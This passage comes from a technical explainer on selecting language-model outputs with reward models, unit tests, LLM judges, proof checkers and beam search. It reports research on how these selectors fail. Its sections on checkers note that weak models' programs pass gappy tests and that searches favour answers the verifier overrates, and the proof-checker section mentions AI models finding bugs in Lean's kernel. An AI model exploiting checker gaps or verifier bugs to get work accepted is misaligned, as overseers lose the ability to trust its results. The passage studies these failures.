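| 100 | 0.063 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.632 | 1.00 |

Scorer A comes closest to the bound at about 100 samples and scorer B at about 10,000. No single scorer follows the bound throughout as the number of samples grows, so the point where the two parts of Huang and colleagues' bound balance does not predict the number of samples at which results with any real scorer peak. Huang and colleagues say that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's errors and that their bounds may be too cautious.

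The bound is looser when errors are more ordinary. In the earlier example with normally distributed quality and noise, the score of the best of 1,000 answers overstates its quality by 2.29, while the bound is 31.6.

Experiments with real reward models give mixed results. When Huang and colleagues used a reward model called OASST to select answers to GSM8K problems, accuracy rose and then fell as n grew for several base policies. This did not happen in Gui and colleagues' tests on the same problems. In their MATH-500 experiment, the Tulu 3 reward model misordered about a quarter of pairs. For such a scorer, an error bound that grows in proportion to n is uninformative from about n = 4, yet accuracy kept rising until n = 64.

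## Resampling until a checker accepts

Many checkers give no graded score. A suite of unit tests, for example, runs a program on fixed inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones, and the program either passes or fails. With a checker like this, a developer can keep sampling until an answer passes. This avoids one way best-of-n can go wrong, because the selection doesn't favour extreme scores. But some wrong answers pass too, and a bigger budget doesn't make a passing answer more trustworthy.

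### How far to trust an accepted answer

Let p be the chance that the base policy answers a given problem correctly, and f the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer. An attempt then produces a right, accepted answer with probability p and a wrong, accepted one with probability (1 − p)f, so the chance that an accepted answer is right is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

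The attempts are independent, so this holds whether the first attempt passes or the fiftieth. (If the checker accepts only a fraction τ of right answers, f/τ takes the place of f.)

Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and a fraction f = 0.05 of wrong ones. On an easy problem, which the base policy solves half the time, an accepted answer is right with probability 0.5/0.525, or 95%. On a hard problem, which it solves once in 100 tries, the probability is 0.01/0.0595, or 17%. The checker multiplies the odds of being right by 1/f = 20 in both cases, but on the hard problem this only raises them from 1:99 to about 1:5.

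Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of ending up with a right answer within N attempts. It is the formula above multiplied by the chance that anything passes:

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}\,\bigl(1-(1-s)^N\bigr),\qquad s=p+(1-p)f$$

With resampling, accuracy rises with N and levels off, but never falls as it can in best-of-n with a bad ranking. On the hard problem, resampling can't exceed 17% accuracy, whatever the budget.

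### When another attempt does more harm than good

A wrong answer and no answer lower accuracy equally, but often they aren't equally bad, since a program with a hidden bug can be worse than no program. Suppose a developer has 100 of the easy problems and 100 of the hard ones, and stops work on each as soon as an answer passes the checker.

| Attempts allowed per problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers from hard problems | Right minus wrong |
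|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 7 | 5 | 44 |
| 4 | 94 | 23 | 18 | 71 |
| 10 | 103 | 43 | 38 | 60 |
| 50 | 111 | 84 | 79 | 27 |

Four attempts are enough to get an accepted answer to about 95 of the easy problems. After that, nearly all new acceptances come from hard problems, where five in six accepted answers are wrong. Going from 4 attempts to 50 adds 17 right answers and 61 wrong ones. If each wrong answer cancels out one right answer, the best budget is 4 attempts, even if computing costs nothing.

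The developer stops after 4 attempts because they don't know which problems are hard, and each rejection is evidence that the problem is hard. After four rejections, the chance that a problem is hard has risen from 50% to 94%. A fifth attempt then has a 4.0% chance of producing a right answer that the checker accepts and a 4.8% chance of producing a wrong answer that it accepts. If the developer knew which problems were hard, it would be best to skip those and keep trying the easy ones until an answer passed.

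A low pass rate is a rough warning that many accepted answers may be wrong, and anyone can measure it without knowing the right answers. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is (1 − p)f divided by the pass rate. If a checker accepts 1% of wrong answers and only one answer in 50 passes, about half of those that pass are wrong. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts re-examined accepted answers and found more wrong ones on problems that had needed more attempts. Language models acting as judges underestimated the problem.

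### Unit tests with gaps

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks. Each task comes with a few unit tests, and the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many more. The researchers used the original tests as the checker and the extended tests to measure true correctness. After removing faulty tasks, they had 150 from HumanEval and 321 from MBPP. Each model supplied at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

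Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the extended tests more often. One task is to return only the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen wrote a program that also rounds each number down to an integer, and the program passed because the original tests contained only integers.

With unlimited attempts, a model's accuracy is the share of its passing programs that are correct, averaged over tasks. Many of the weaker models had a lower accuracy by this measure than GPT-4o had on a single attempt, so no number of attempts would let them catch up. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. In 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

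The researchers then penalized errors. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and finding no passing program scored 0. They replayed the 200 HumanEval samples in 1,000 random orders and averaged the score for each number of attempts. When an error lost 4 points, the best number of attempts was at most 5 for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models that they plotted. When the penalty was high enough, making no attempts scored best.

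They explain this as in the invented example, by a mix of easy and hard tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B, they estimated that 58% of tasks were easy, with an 87% success rate, and the rest hard, with a 13% success rate. The tests accepted about a quarter of wrong programs. With these figures, the best budget is 3 attempts if the penalty for an error is 0.7 points, 2 attempts if it is 1 point, and 1 attempt if it is 2 points. If the penalty is above about 5 points, even the first attempt loses points on average.

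The small budgets are not a general rule. When the penalty for an error was low, the best number of attempts was much higher for some models, including the Code Llama family, because their share of wrong programs grew more slowly. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain this difference between models. They also had no evidence about how large the penalty for a bug is in real use, and the best budget depends heavily on that.

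A reward model with a pass mark can have the same problem. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, had a small language model continue 1,000 negative film reviews in a positive tone, and used a separate sentiment model as the measure of true quality. When the number of samples increased from 1 to 32, average quality improved, but the number of bad texts that scored highest and also cleared the pass mark rose from 104 to 210. Sampling in two batches of 16, with a higher pass mark, cut that number to 63 and lowered average quality only slightly, from 0.486 to 0.466.

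### Finding a right answer and recognizing it

OpenAI researchers found a similar limit in 2021, using a trained verifier instead of tests. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, they introduced GSM8K and trained a 6-billion-parameter verifier to estimate the probability that a solution was correct. Accuracy improved as the number of solutions per problem increased to 400, then started to fall. The researchers suggested that larger searches were finding wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly.

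This verifier gave graded scores, so accuracy could fall and not just level off. Its training labels were also imperfect, because a solution counted as correct if it reached the right final answer, even through bad reasoning. Choosing the final answer by a vote among several top-ranked solutions helped. Voting worked best with the top 3 to 5 of 100 solutions, and with about the top 30 of 3,200. Verification was still a big improvement overall. It let the 6B model slightly outperform a 175B model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on the same problems and sampled once per problem.

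In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) took sampling much further, to 10,000 solutions per problem. On 128 problems from MATH, a competition mathematics dataset, they compared pass@n for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the accuracy of answers chosen by majority vote, by a reward model, or by a vote weighted by reward-model scores.

| Samples per problem | At least one correct answer (pass@n) | Accuracy of the selection method that gained most |
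|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.9% | 40.50% |
| 10,000 | 98.44% | 41.41% |

Drawing a hundred times as many samples raised pass@n by 15.5 points but raised the accuracy of the chosen answer by less than one point. A majority vote can't use a rare correct answer, since it returns the most common one. The reward model could have picked the rare answer, but it usually didn't.

Some of those correct answers may be lucky guesses, because the researchers checked only the final answer. They read 105 GSM8K solutions that reached the right answer and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them, so guessing doesn't explain much there. Guessing may matter more for very weak models on MATH, such as Pythia-160M, which went from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000.

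On programming tasks, where tests selected the programs, the gap seemed to disappear. An open DeepSeek model solved 56% of SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, with 250 attempts per task, up from 15.9% with one attempt. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. But the same tests both selected the programs and measured success, so this comparison could not reveal wrong programs that passed. Stroebl and colleagues point out that measuring success this way would have hidden their own gap.

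Brown and colleagues found other faults in the tests. On 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite tasks, the tests gave different results for the same program from one run to the next. In CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct. False rejections do less damage than false acceptances when the budget is large, because another correct answer will come along, but they do more damage when the budget is small. In data that Iyengar analysed, a software agent with one attempt per issue solved 32.5% of issues without a checker and 25.1% when a language model had to approve its work first.

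### Stronger models and shared blind spots

A better base policy raises p, but it can also raise f. Iyengar measured how often each model's wrong HumanEval programs passed the original tests and found a rate of 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the ranking by this rate almost matched the ranking by accuracy. A strong model's mistakes are presumably closer to correct programs, so a few simple tests are less likely to catch them.

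Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' result, but the two papers define "false positive rate" differently. Iyengar's rate is the share of wrong programs that pass, and it rises with a model's ability. Stroebl and colleagues mostly mean the share of passing programs that are wrong, which falls with ability. Both trends can hold together. Suppose Vicuna-7B were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 85%. By the formula, an accepted program would be right 88% of the time for Vicuna and 95% for GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o's wrong programs pass about 20 times as often.

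Stroebl and colleagues suspected that weak models do badly under resampling because they tend to write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests. Iyengar's figures, from the same programs, suggest instead that weak models' mistakes are the easiest to catch but that there are far more of them. The worrying case is a strong model working on problems at the edge of its ability. With p = 0.1 and f = 0.31, only about a quarter of accepted answers are right. Anyone who switches to a stronger base policy should therefore measure the checker's error rate again.

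Adding checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar looked at eight language models judging 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems. A judge picked at random accepted a wrong answer about half the time. If the judges' errors were independent, at least six of the eight would accept the same wrong answer about 15% of the time. They did so a third of the time.

A majority vote makes accepted answers less reliable whenever it multiplies f, the rate of accepting wrong answers, by more than it multiplies τ, the rate of accepting right ones, because only the ratio f/τ matters. On MATH-500, moving from one judge call to a majority of nine raised f from 50.7% to 53.4% and τ from 93.1% to 95.5%. The share of problems with a right final answer hardly changed. On GPQA, the judges were less often wrong about the same answers, and using nine calls raised accuracy by 4.8 points with 64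 samples per question.

### Proof checkers

A sound proof checker never accepts a wrong proof, so f = 0 and the formula gives 100% for any p above zero. A proof that passes on the millionth attempt is as good as one that passes on the first. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, usually by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs.

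On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and they didn't need to know how many failed attempts had come before it.

Real proof checkers have bugs. Breitner recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good that year at finding bugs in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof, and in other checkers. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit one unless asked to. Still, the formula shows why even rare bugs matter for hard theorems. If one attempt in a billion is a correct proof (p) and one in a billion is a wrong proof accepted because of a bug (f), an accepted proof is as likely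 to be wrong as right. For accepted proofs to be reliable, f has to be small compared with p.

Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the Riemann proof, so a false proof would have had to get past all of them. Two of the checkers, including Breitner's con-leche, have also been proved never to accept a false proof, assuming set theory is sound. This deals with blind spots that separately written checkers might share. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also includes a check showing that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. An extra axiom could have assumed what the proof was supposed to show.

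The formal statement might still not mean what people think it means. For the Riemann hypothesis, this risk is very small. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a formal statement that experts had vetted, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes it. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches this statement exactly.

The gap can be much wider. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such claims, reports that around 45% of them came with Lean code. According to a passage from the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code have code that doesn't even state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code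 is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than this, and the checker worked correctly, but a reader who took "checked in Lean" to cover the whole paper would have been wrong.

Brown and colleagues suggest translating informal problems into Lean so that a proof checker can check the answers. The result is then only as reliable as the translation. If the translation accidentally states an easier problem, every attempt is checked against the wrong statement, and more sampling only makes it more likely that some proof of that statement passes.

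## Search that selects after every reasoning step

Best-of-n and resampling score only finished answers, so if a solution goes wrong in its second line, the base policy still writes all the remaining lines before the verifier scores it. Step-level search scores partial solutions, drops the weak ones and uses the budget to extend the rest. It can reach correct answers that plain sampling would almost never produce. But because it selects after every step, scoring errors have many more chances to affect which solutions are kept.

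### Beam search on a small problem

Beam search is the simplest common form. The base policy writes K candidate first steps, a verifier scores them, and the search keeps the best b. The base policy then writes K/b continuations of each one kept, so there are K candidates again. The cycle repeats until the b remaining solutions are complete, and the search returns the highest-scoring one as the answer.

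The example below uses K = 4, b = 2 and invented scores. The problem is to find the cost of 12 pens after a 25% discount, when a pack of three costs £2. The right answer is £6.

| Round | Candidate | Score | Can lead to £6? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 12 pens make 4 packs | 0.82 | Yes | Kept |
| 1 | B: At £2 each, 12 pens cost £24 | 0.71 | No | Kept |
| 1 | C: After the discount, a pack costs £1.50 | 0.64 | Yes | Dropped |
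| 1 | D: 12 ÷ 2 makes 6 packs | 0.30 | No | Dropped |
| 2 | A, then: 4 packs cost £8 | 0.78 | Yes | Kept |
| 2 | A, then: 4 packs cost £12 | 0.40 | No | Dropped |
| 2 | B, then: 25% off £24 leaves £18 | 0.85 | No | Kept, finished |
| 2 | B, then: 25% off £24 leaves £23.75 | 0.22 | No | Dropped |
| 3 | A, £8, then: 25% off leaves £6 | 0.83 | Yes | Kept, finished |
| 3 | A, £8, then: 25% off leaves £7.75 | 0.20 | No | Dropped |

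The search returns £18, because that solution scores 0.85 and the correct one scores 0.83. A narrower beam with b = 1 would have followed only A and probably returned £6.

With lookahead, the base policy extends each partial solution by a few steps, or all the way to an ending, and the verifier scores the result. This gives the verifier more information but requires generating extra text for every candidate. Tree search also records abandoned branches so that it can return to them. In Monte Carlo tree search, the best-known version, the program repeatedly moves down the tree from the start, favours branches that have scored well or that it has rarely tried, and updates the scores along its path.

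### Two ways to lose a correct answer

In the pen example, the search kept the correct solution until the end, but a wrong one scored higher. The verifier had overrated B and its continuation, so the search used half its budget there and produced a polished wrong answer. Steering means that the search moves towards steps the verifier overrates, as it did here.

Changing one score would have caused a different failure, called pruning, in which the search drops every valid path. If "4 packs cost £8" had scored 0.38, its wrong sibling would have survived in its place, and neither remaining solution could have reached £6. Later steps can't recover a dropped path because beam search only extends the paths it kept.

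Pruning and steering have different causes and symptoms, though papers often attribute both to "verifier errors". Pruning lowers pass@n, while steering can ruin the final choice without changing pass@n. When valid candidates are scarce, random noise in the scores is enough to cause pruning. Steering requires a type of wrong step that consistently scores too high. A wider beam protects against pruning because it keeps more candidates, but it can make steering worse, as happened when the wider beam kept B.

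### More pressure from the same number of answers

Picking the best of b plain samples makes any answer at most b times as likely. Beam search also finishes with b answers, but its limit is far higher. Follow one particular solution y that takes T steps. On average, the K opening candidates contain its first step K times as often as a single sample would. Each later round writes K/b continuations of every survivor, and selection can only remove copies. The expected number of copies of y among the b finished answers, and so the chance of returning it, is therefore at most

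$$b\left(\frac{K}{b}\right)^{T}P(y)$$

where P(y) is its probability under the base policy. With K = 64, b = 8 and five steps, the limit is about 262,000 times P(y), against 8 times for best-of-8. The search writes 320 steps in total, as much text as 64 plain solutions, and best-of-64 has a limit of only 64.

This multiplication makes search attractive. If the base policy gets each of five steps right one time in ten, it writes a correct solution once in 100,000 tries, and plain sampling needs about 69,000 attempts for an even chance of finding one. A search that writes 64 candidates for each step, and always recognizes a right one, succeeds 99% of the time after writing 320 steps. But search also multiplies the chance of a solution made of five overrated steps, even one the base policy would rarely write unaided, so the n-fold limit on harm gives much less protection here than in best-of-n.

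*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this trade-off. In its setting, the base policy's probabilities determine which partial solutions are kept, and a reward model is used only at the end, to select the final answer. If the base policy always gives the correct next step a probability of at least 1/C, the number of samples needed per step to keep the correct path grows with C and with the square of the solution's length, up to logarithmic factors. Best-of-n guarantees instead depend on the coverage coefficient of the whole answer, which is the product of the coefficients of its steps. In the five-step example, C is 10 and the product is 100,000.

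The loss from the reward model's errors still scales with the whole-answer coefficient. For a root-mean-square error of ε, the bound allows a loss of 2√(100,000 ε²), which is 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1 even if ε is 0.001. More search doesn't reduce this part of the bound, and He and colleagues construct cases with losses of that order.

Their guarantee applies to a modified beam search that discards any candidate step making up too small a share of the samples. Without this filter, a few rare steps can displace the correct one by chance, and on some problems beam search loses the correct path at least half the time unless it draws more than C²/16 samples per step. The guarantee also assumes that the base policy gives the correct path a higher probability than any other path of the same length, so it does not apply when the policy's most likely path of that length is wrong.

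### Search against plain sampling

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024), an influential early study, compared beam search with best-of-n using Google's PaLM 2 on the MATH problems. Beam search did better at small budgets but lost its lead at large ones, and on easy questions it got worse as the budget grew. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five difficulty levels, by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts, and chose the best method for each level. At some budgets, this nearly matched best-of-n while using a quarter of the compute, not counting the compute used to estimate difficulty.

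Their first process reward model, trained on human judgements of steps written by GPT-4, was easy to exploit on PaLM 2's solutions, even with best-of-n sampling. They suspected that PaLM 2's steps were too unlike the training data. They trained its replacement on PaLM 2's own attempts to finish partial solutions. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) later found that the best search method depends heavily on the base policy and the process reward model as well as on difficulty. With well-chosen settings, a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500.

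The most detailed study of where search goes wrong is *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, by Yu, Li and Wang (2025). They ran beam search on GSM8K and MATH with two base policies, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. The verifier was either a value model, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer, or a process reward model.

They compared a search that finished b solutions with b plain samples and measured pass@n for both. With one finished solution, search was ahead, by more than 20 points with the process reward model on GSM8K. With 32, it was behind on both datasets with both scoring models. With the process reward model, it trailed by about 5 points on GSM8K and nearly 30 on MATH. With the value model, it trailed by about 10 and 20 points, respectively. Search fell behind despite a much larger budget, since it wrote eight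 candidates for every one it kept.

The next table shows how many points search gained or lost against plain sampling with DeepSeekMath on MATH, by difficulty level.

| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
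| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, with no level 5 problems in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search fell furthest behind plain sampling on the harder problems, which seems to contradict Snell and colleagues, who found search most useful there. Much of the difference probably comes from how success was measured. Snell and colleagues scored only the answer the system returned, while Yu and colleagues used pass@n, which credits plain sampling for rare correct solutions even if no selector would have found them. Yu and colleagues therefore show that search loses correct paths, but not that the returned answer is always worse. Pass@n matters most when a proof checker or a good test suite makes the final choice.

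To find the cause, they examined failed searches that used the value model with b = 8 and K = 64. In 77% to 89% of these failures, depending on the model and dataset, the search had at least one valid candidate at some step but kept none. In the rest, the base policy wrote no valid candidate at some step.

A candidate counted as valid if any of 16 attempts to finish it reached the right answer (4 attempts on GSM8K). A candidate that succeeds only once in 20 tries passes the 16-attempt test more than half the time, so some of the dropped paths would probably have failed even if kept. Even so, pruning is clearly a large part of the problem.

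With b fixed at 8, raising K to write more candidates per round left pass@n flat or lowered it. In a separate test of the first round alone, with up to 256 candidates, the share of problems with a valid candidate kept rising, but the verifier's success at keeping one barely improved and sometimes fell.

Yu and colleagues then tried choosing survivors at random, with higher-scoring candidates somewhat more likely to survive. Even the most random version, in which the scores had very little influence, kept a valid candidate more often than taking the top eight did, by 6 points on MATH and 11 points on levels missing from training. The top eight may often resemble one another and so fail together. However, this test covered only single rounds, and a whole search with nearly random selection would lose most of the verifier's benefit.

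They also tested a form of lookahead, in which the base policy finished each candidate once and the same value model scored the complete solution. Using that score alone improved selection by 2 to 6 points.

### How wide a beam should be

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, offer a formula for when to stop widening. They imagine a pool with one correct candidate and n − 1 wrong ones. The correct one is better by Δ, and every score contains independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The highest of the wrong scores rises with the size of the pool, by roughly σ√(2 log(n − 1)), while the correct candidate gets only one draw. The two are level at

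$$\hat n = 1+e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}$$

In one version of beam search, a beam of width k produces k² candidates per round, so the largest useful width is the square root of the number of candidates allowed per round, rounded down.

| Quality gap divided by noise, Δ/σ | Largest useful pool | Largest useful width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 2.33 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |
| 4 | 2,982 | 54 |

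A small improvement in the scorer therefore allows a much wider beam. But the formula doesn't mark the point where search becomes harmful, although Dalal and colleagues read it that way. At Δ/σ = 2.33 with 16 candidates, the correct one still has the top score about 70% of the time, compared with a 1 in 16 chance of picking it at random. As in best-of-n, selecting by score is at least as good as picking at random at any width if the noise is independent and equal in size across candidates.

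The experiments used 5,975 questions from ten subjects, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and widths up to 4. The two scorers were perplexity, which measures how predictable a model's text is to that same model, and a process reward model.

| Base policy | Perplexity, width 1 → 4 | Process reward model, width 1 → 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% → 71.4% | 71.7% → 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% → 54.3% | 59.2% → 65.4% |
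| Mistral-7B | 42.4% → 38.5% | 42.3% → 51.2% |

The losses with perplexity are within about one and a half standard errors, so they may be noise. If they are real, something other than independent errors must explain them, perhaps that the models assign especially high probability to some wrong steps. In one biology problem, the search chose a path to a wrong answer over a path to the right one by a margin of 0.009, and in 44% of selections on that subject the top two scores were less than 0.1 apart. Dalal and colleagues suggest checking these margins on a small trial run, which can be done without knowing the correct answers. With the process reward model, accuracy was highest at width 4, the widest they had the resources to test, so the experiments never reached the predicted decline.

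A robotics experiment did find worse results with a wider beam. In *Look Ahead*, Zeer, Shbib and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot push a T-shaped block onto a target, and scored each plan by how much of the target the block would cover a few moves later. When they widened the beam from 4 to 8, the running time nearly doubled and the success rate fell from 18% to 10%. That drop is only four episodes out of 50, which could easily be chance.

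### Small errors over many steps, and backtracking

In long solutions, errors that look harmless at one step can also add up. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for methods that sample each step in proportion to its probability under the base policy times a verifier's estimate of its value. The aim is to reproduce the base policy's own mix of good answers, not to find the single best one.

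In one example, the base policy writes a string of the letters *a*, *b* and *c* at random, and any string without a *c* is good. The verifier is exact except that it overrates strings ending in *a* by, say, 10%. The sampler then writes *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 10,000 letters, it writes about 5,240 *a*'s, while a correct sampler would write 5,000, give or take 50. Every string is still good, but the distribution of strings is almost completely different from the correct one.

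In a second example, the verifier's estimate reflects the quality of everything except the newest step. Each estimate is within a factor of two of the truth, but it does not help choose the next step, so the output is no better than the base policy's.

Beam search can fail even when the verifier correctly predicts the base policy's average reward from each partial answer. Suppose an answer consists of 20 binary choices. If the first choice is 1, the reward is always about 0.002. If it is 0, the reward is 1 when the last ten choices are all 0, and 0 otherwise. A random continuation from 0 succeeds about once in 1,000 tries, so the average reward after starting with 0 is about 0.001, half that of starting with 1. A beam of up to 512 partial answers will therefore have dropped every path to the reward of 1 by the tenth choice. The search fails because the base policy's average reward from a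 partial answer can be much lower than the reward the search could reach from there.

Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy, VGB, lets the sampler delete steps as well as add them as it moves at random through the tree of partial solutions. The weight for adding a step is the step's probability under the base model times the verifier's estimate for the resulting solution. The weight for deleting the last step is the verifier's estimate for the current partial solution. Doubling the estimate for a partial solution therefore makes VGB more likely to enter it, but also more likely to back out of it. These effects cancel in the long run, so errors on partial solutions don't change which finished answers VGB produces.

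The strongest guarantee requires an exact score for finished answers and estimates for partial ones that are always within a fixed factor of the true value. The number of moves then grows with the square of the solution's length, or with the cube once restarts are included. For 50 steps, the square alone is 2,500, while a sampler that never goes back makes 50 moves. The paper also constructs cases where the verifier's average squared error is small, but no method can recover the right answers from its scores alone.

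The tests were small. On the letter task with a trained verifier, VGB stayed closer to the correct mix than the forward-only sampler, and its advantage grew with length. When a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB matched the correct spread of lengths more closely (an error of 70 against 92) but did about equally well on two other measures. These results support the theory but don't show that backtracking would fix Yu and colleagues' searches on competition mathematics.

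### Spending the budget by uncertainty

Another approach, which takes less compute, is to detect when the verifier's scores are unreliable. In *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2026) give an example from a beam search on MATH, where a process reward model scored a step with a calculation error at 0.85 and a correct step at 0.76. They rescored both steps many times, switching off a random part of the reward model each time. The wrong step's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.18 and the correct step's about 0.03, so the wrong step's lead of 0.09 was weak evidence that it was better.

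The method rescores promising but uncertain candidates, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning allocates the search budget. Its reported accuracy is higher than that of competing search methods on MATH-500 and on problems from AIME, a harder competition.

They also model how mistakes accumulate. Suppose one step in ten includes a candidate unlike the verifier's training data, the verifier chooses wrongly at half of those steps, and each wrong choice lowers the chance of success by 20 points. The expected loss grows in proportion to the number of steps and reaches 20 points after 20 steps. They prove that averaging a growing number of rescorings as the search proceeds slows this growth to roughly the square root of the number of steps. Their selection rule also adds a bonus for uncertainty, but every candidate in a round gets the same bonus, so it can't change their ranking, and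 the gain comes from the averaging.

The proof assumes that the rescored values are right on average. If every version of the verifier overrates the same kind of step, the scores will agree and still be wrong. Rescoring should therefore help more against pruning caused by noise than against steering.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025) followed up their study of failed searches with *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, in which they trained value models that also estimate how uncertain their scores are. The search then chooses which candidates to keep partly at random, so an uncertain candidate can survive despite a mediocre score. On GSM8K with 16 samples, this raised pass@n from 85.8% to 90.5%.

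Other methods use uncertainty mainly to save compute. The robot controller from Zeer and colleagues first simulates its default move and starts a full search only if that move would lose more than 5 points of coverage. This cut running time to about a third without lowering success rates in the settings they compared.

In language models, much of the waste comes from repetition. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* that most continuations of the same partial solution were near-duplicates that led to only a few distinct answers. Their method generates fewer continuations when the candidate steps are similar. With Qwen3-32B and Monte Carlo tree search on MATH-500, it generated about 90% less text, and accuracy was 89%, compared with 88% without it. With beam search on the same model, it generated about a quarter less text.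 The search still keeps candidates based on the verifier's scores, so a step that the verifier consistently overrates is as likely to be kept as before.

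## Repeated rounds of selection, and reinforcement learning

Best-of-n and beam search leave the base policy unchanged, so selection for each new question starts from the model's original mix of answers. Developers can also train the model on the selected answers. The next round of selection starts from a higher-scoring mix, and the effects of the rounds multiply.

### How budgets multiply

Suppose training on best-of-n winners works perfectly, so that a single answer from the trained model has the same distribution as a winner. Its score percentile, measured against the original base policy, is below t with probability $t^n$. Taking the best of m answers from the trained model raises that probability to the power m:

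$$P(\text{winner's percentile} \le t) = (t^n)^m = t^{mn}$$

Taking the best of m samples from a policy that exactly reproduces best-of-n gives the same distribution as best-of-mn from the original policy. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method on this identity. The identity holds only if every round ranks answers the same way, so it fails if developers retrain the reward model between rounds.

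Ten perfect rounds of best-of-4 therefore have the same effect as one round of best-of-$4^{10}$, which is about a million samples, although the developers draw only 40 answers per prompt. The table shows what happens to a hypothetical wrong answer that outscores every other answer and that the base policy writes once in a million tries.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent n | KL divergence from the base policy (nats) | Chance of the wrong answer |
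|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.0004% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 5.9 | 0.1% |
| 8 | 65,536 | 10.1 | 6% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 12.9 | 65% |
| 11 | 4,194,304 | 14.2 | 98% |

The wrong answer stays rare for most of the training and then takes over within about three rounds. Each round looks like a small change because it moves the model only 0.64 nats from the previous round's model. The limit on harm also quadruples each round, from 4 times the base policy's average after one round to about a million times after ten.

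Errors that are more common lower quality much sooner. In the earlier example, where the highest-scoring 5% of answers are worthless, average quality is 0.62 after one perfect round of best-of-4, 0.39 after two and 0.04 after three.

### Training a model on its own winners

The simplest form of repeated selection is expert iteration. Developers sample several answers to each prompt, keep the best, fine-tune the model to imitate them, and repeat. Best-of-n distillation has a more exact target: a model whose single answers have the same distribution as the answers best-of-n selects. The user then gets the benefit of selection from one sample.

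Sessa and colleagues combine two training signals. One trains the model to imitate the winning answers, which on its own can spread the model's probability over too many answers. The other rewards the model's own answers for reaching a high score percentile, which on its own can make the answers too uniform.

The practical version, J-BOND, needs three answers per prompt at each step. One comes from the model in training and two from an "anchor", a copy of the model that lags behind. The model learns to imitate the better of the two anchor answers. Its own answer gets a penalty of log 16 only if it scores below both anchor answers. An answer at the anchor's median falls below both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is log 2, the same as under a reward equal to the logarithm of the percentile. After each step the anchor moves slightly towards the model in training, so the target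 keeps rising.

Errors also do less damage with small repeated steps than with one large step. If an answer's true percentile is 0.90 and training estimates it at 0.95, the answer gets about 2.25 times its proper weight under best-of-16 but only 6% too much under best-of-2.

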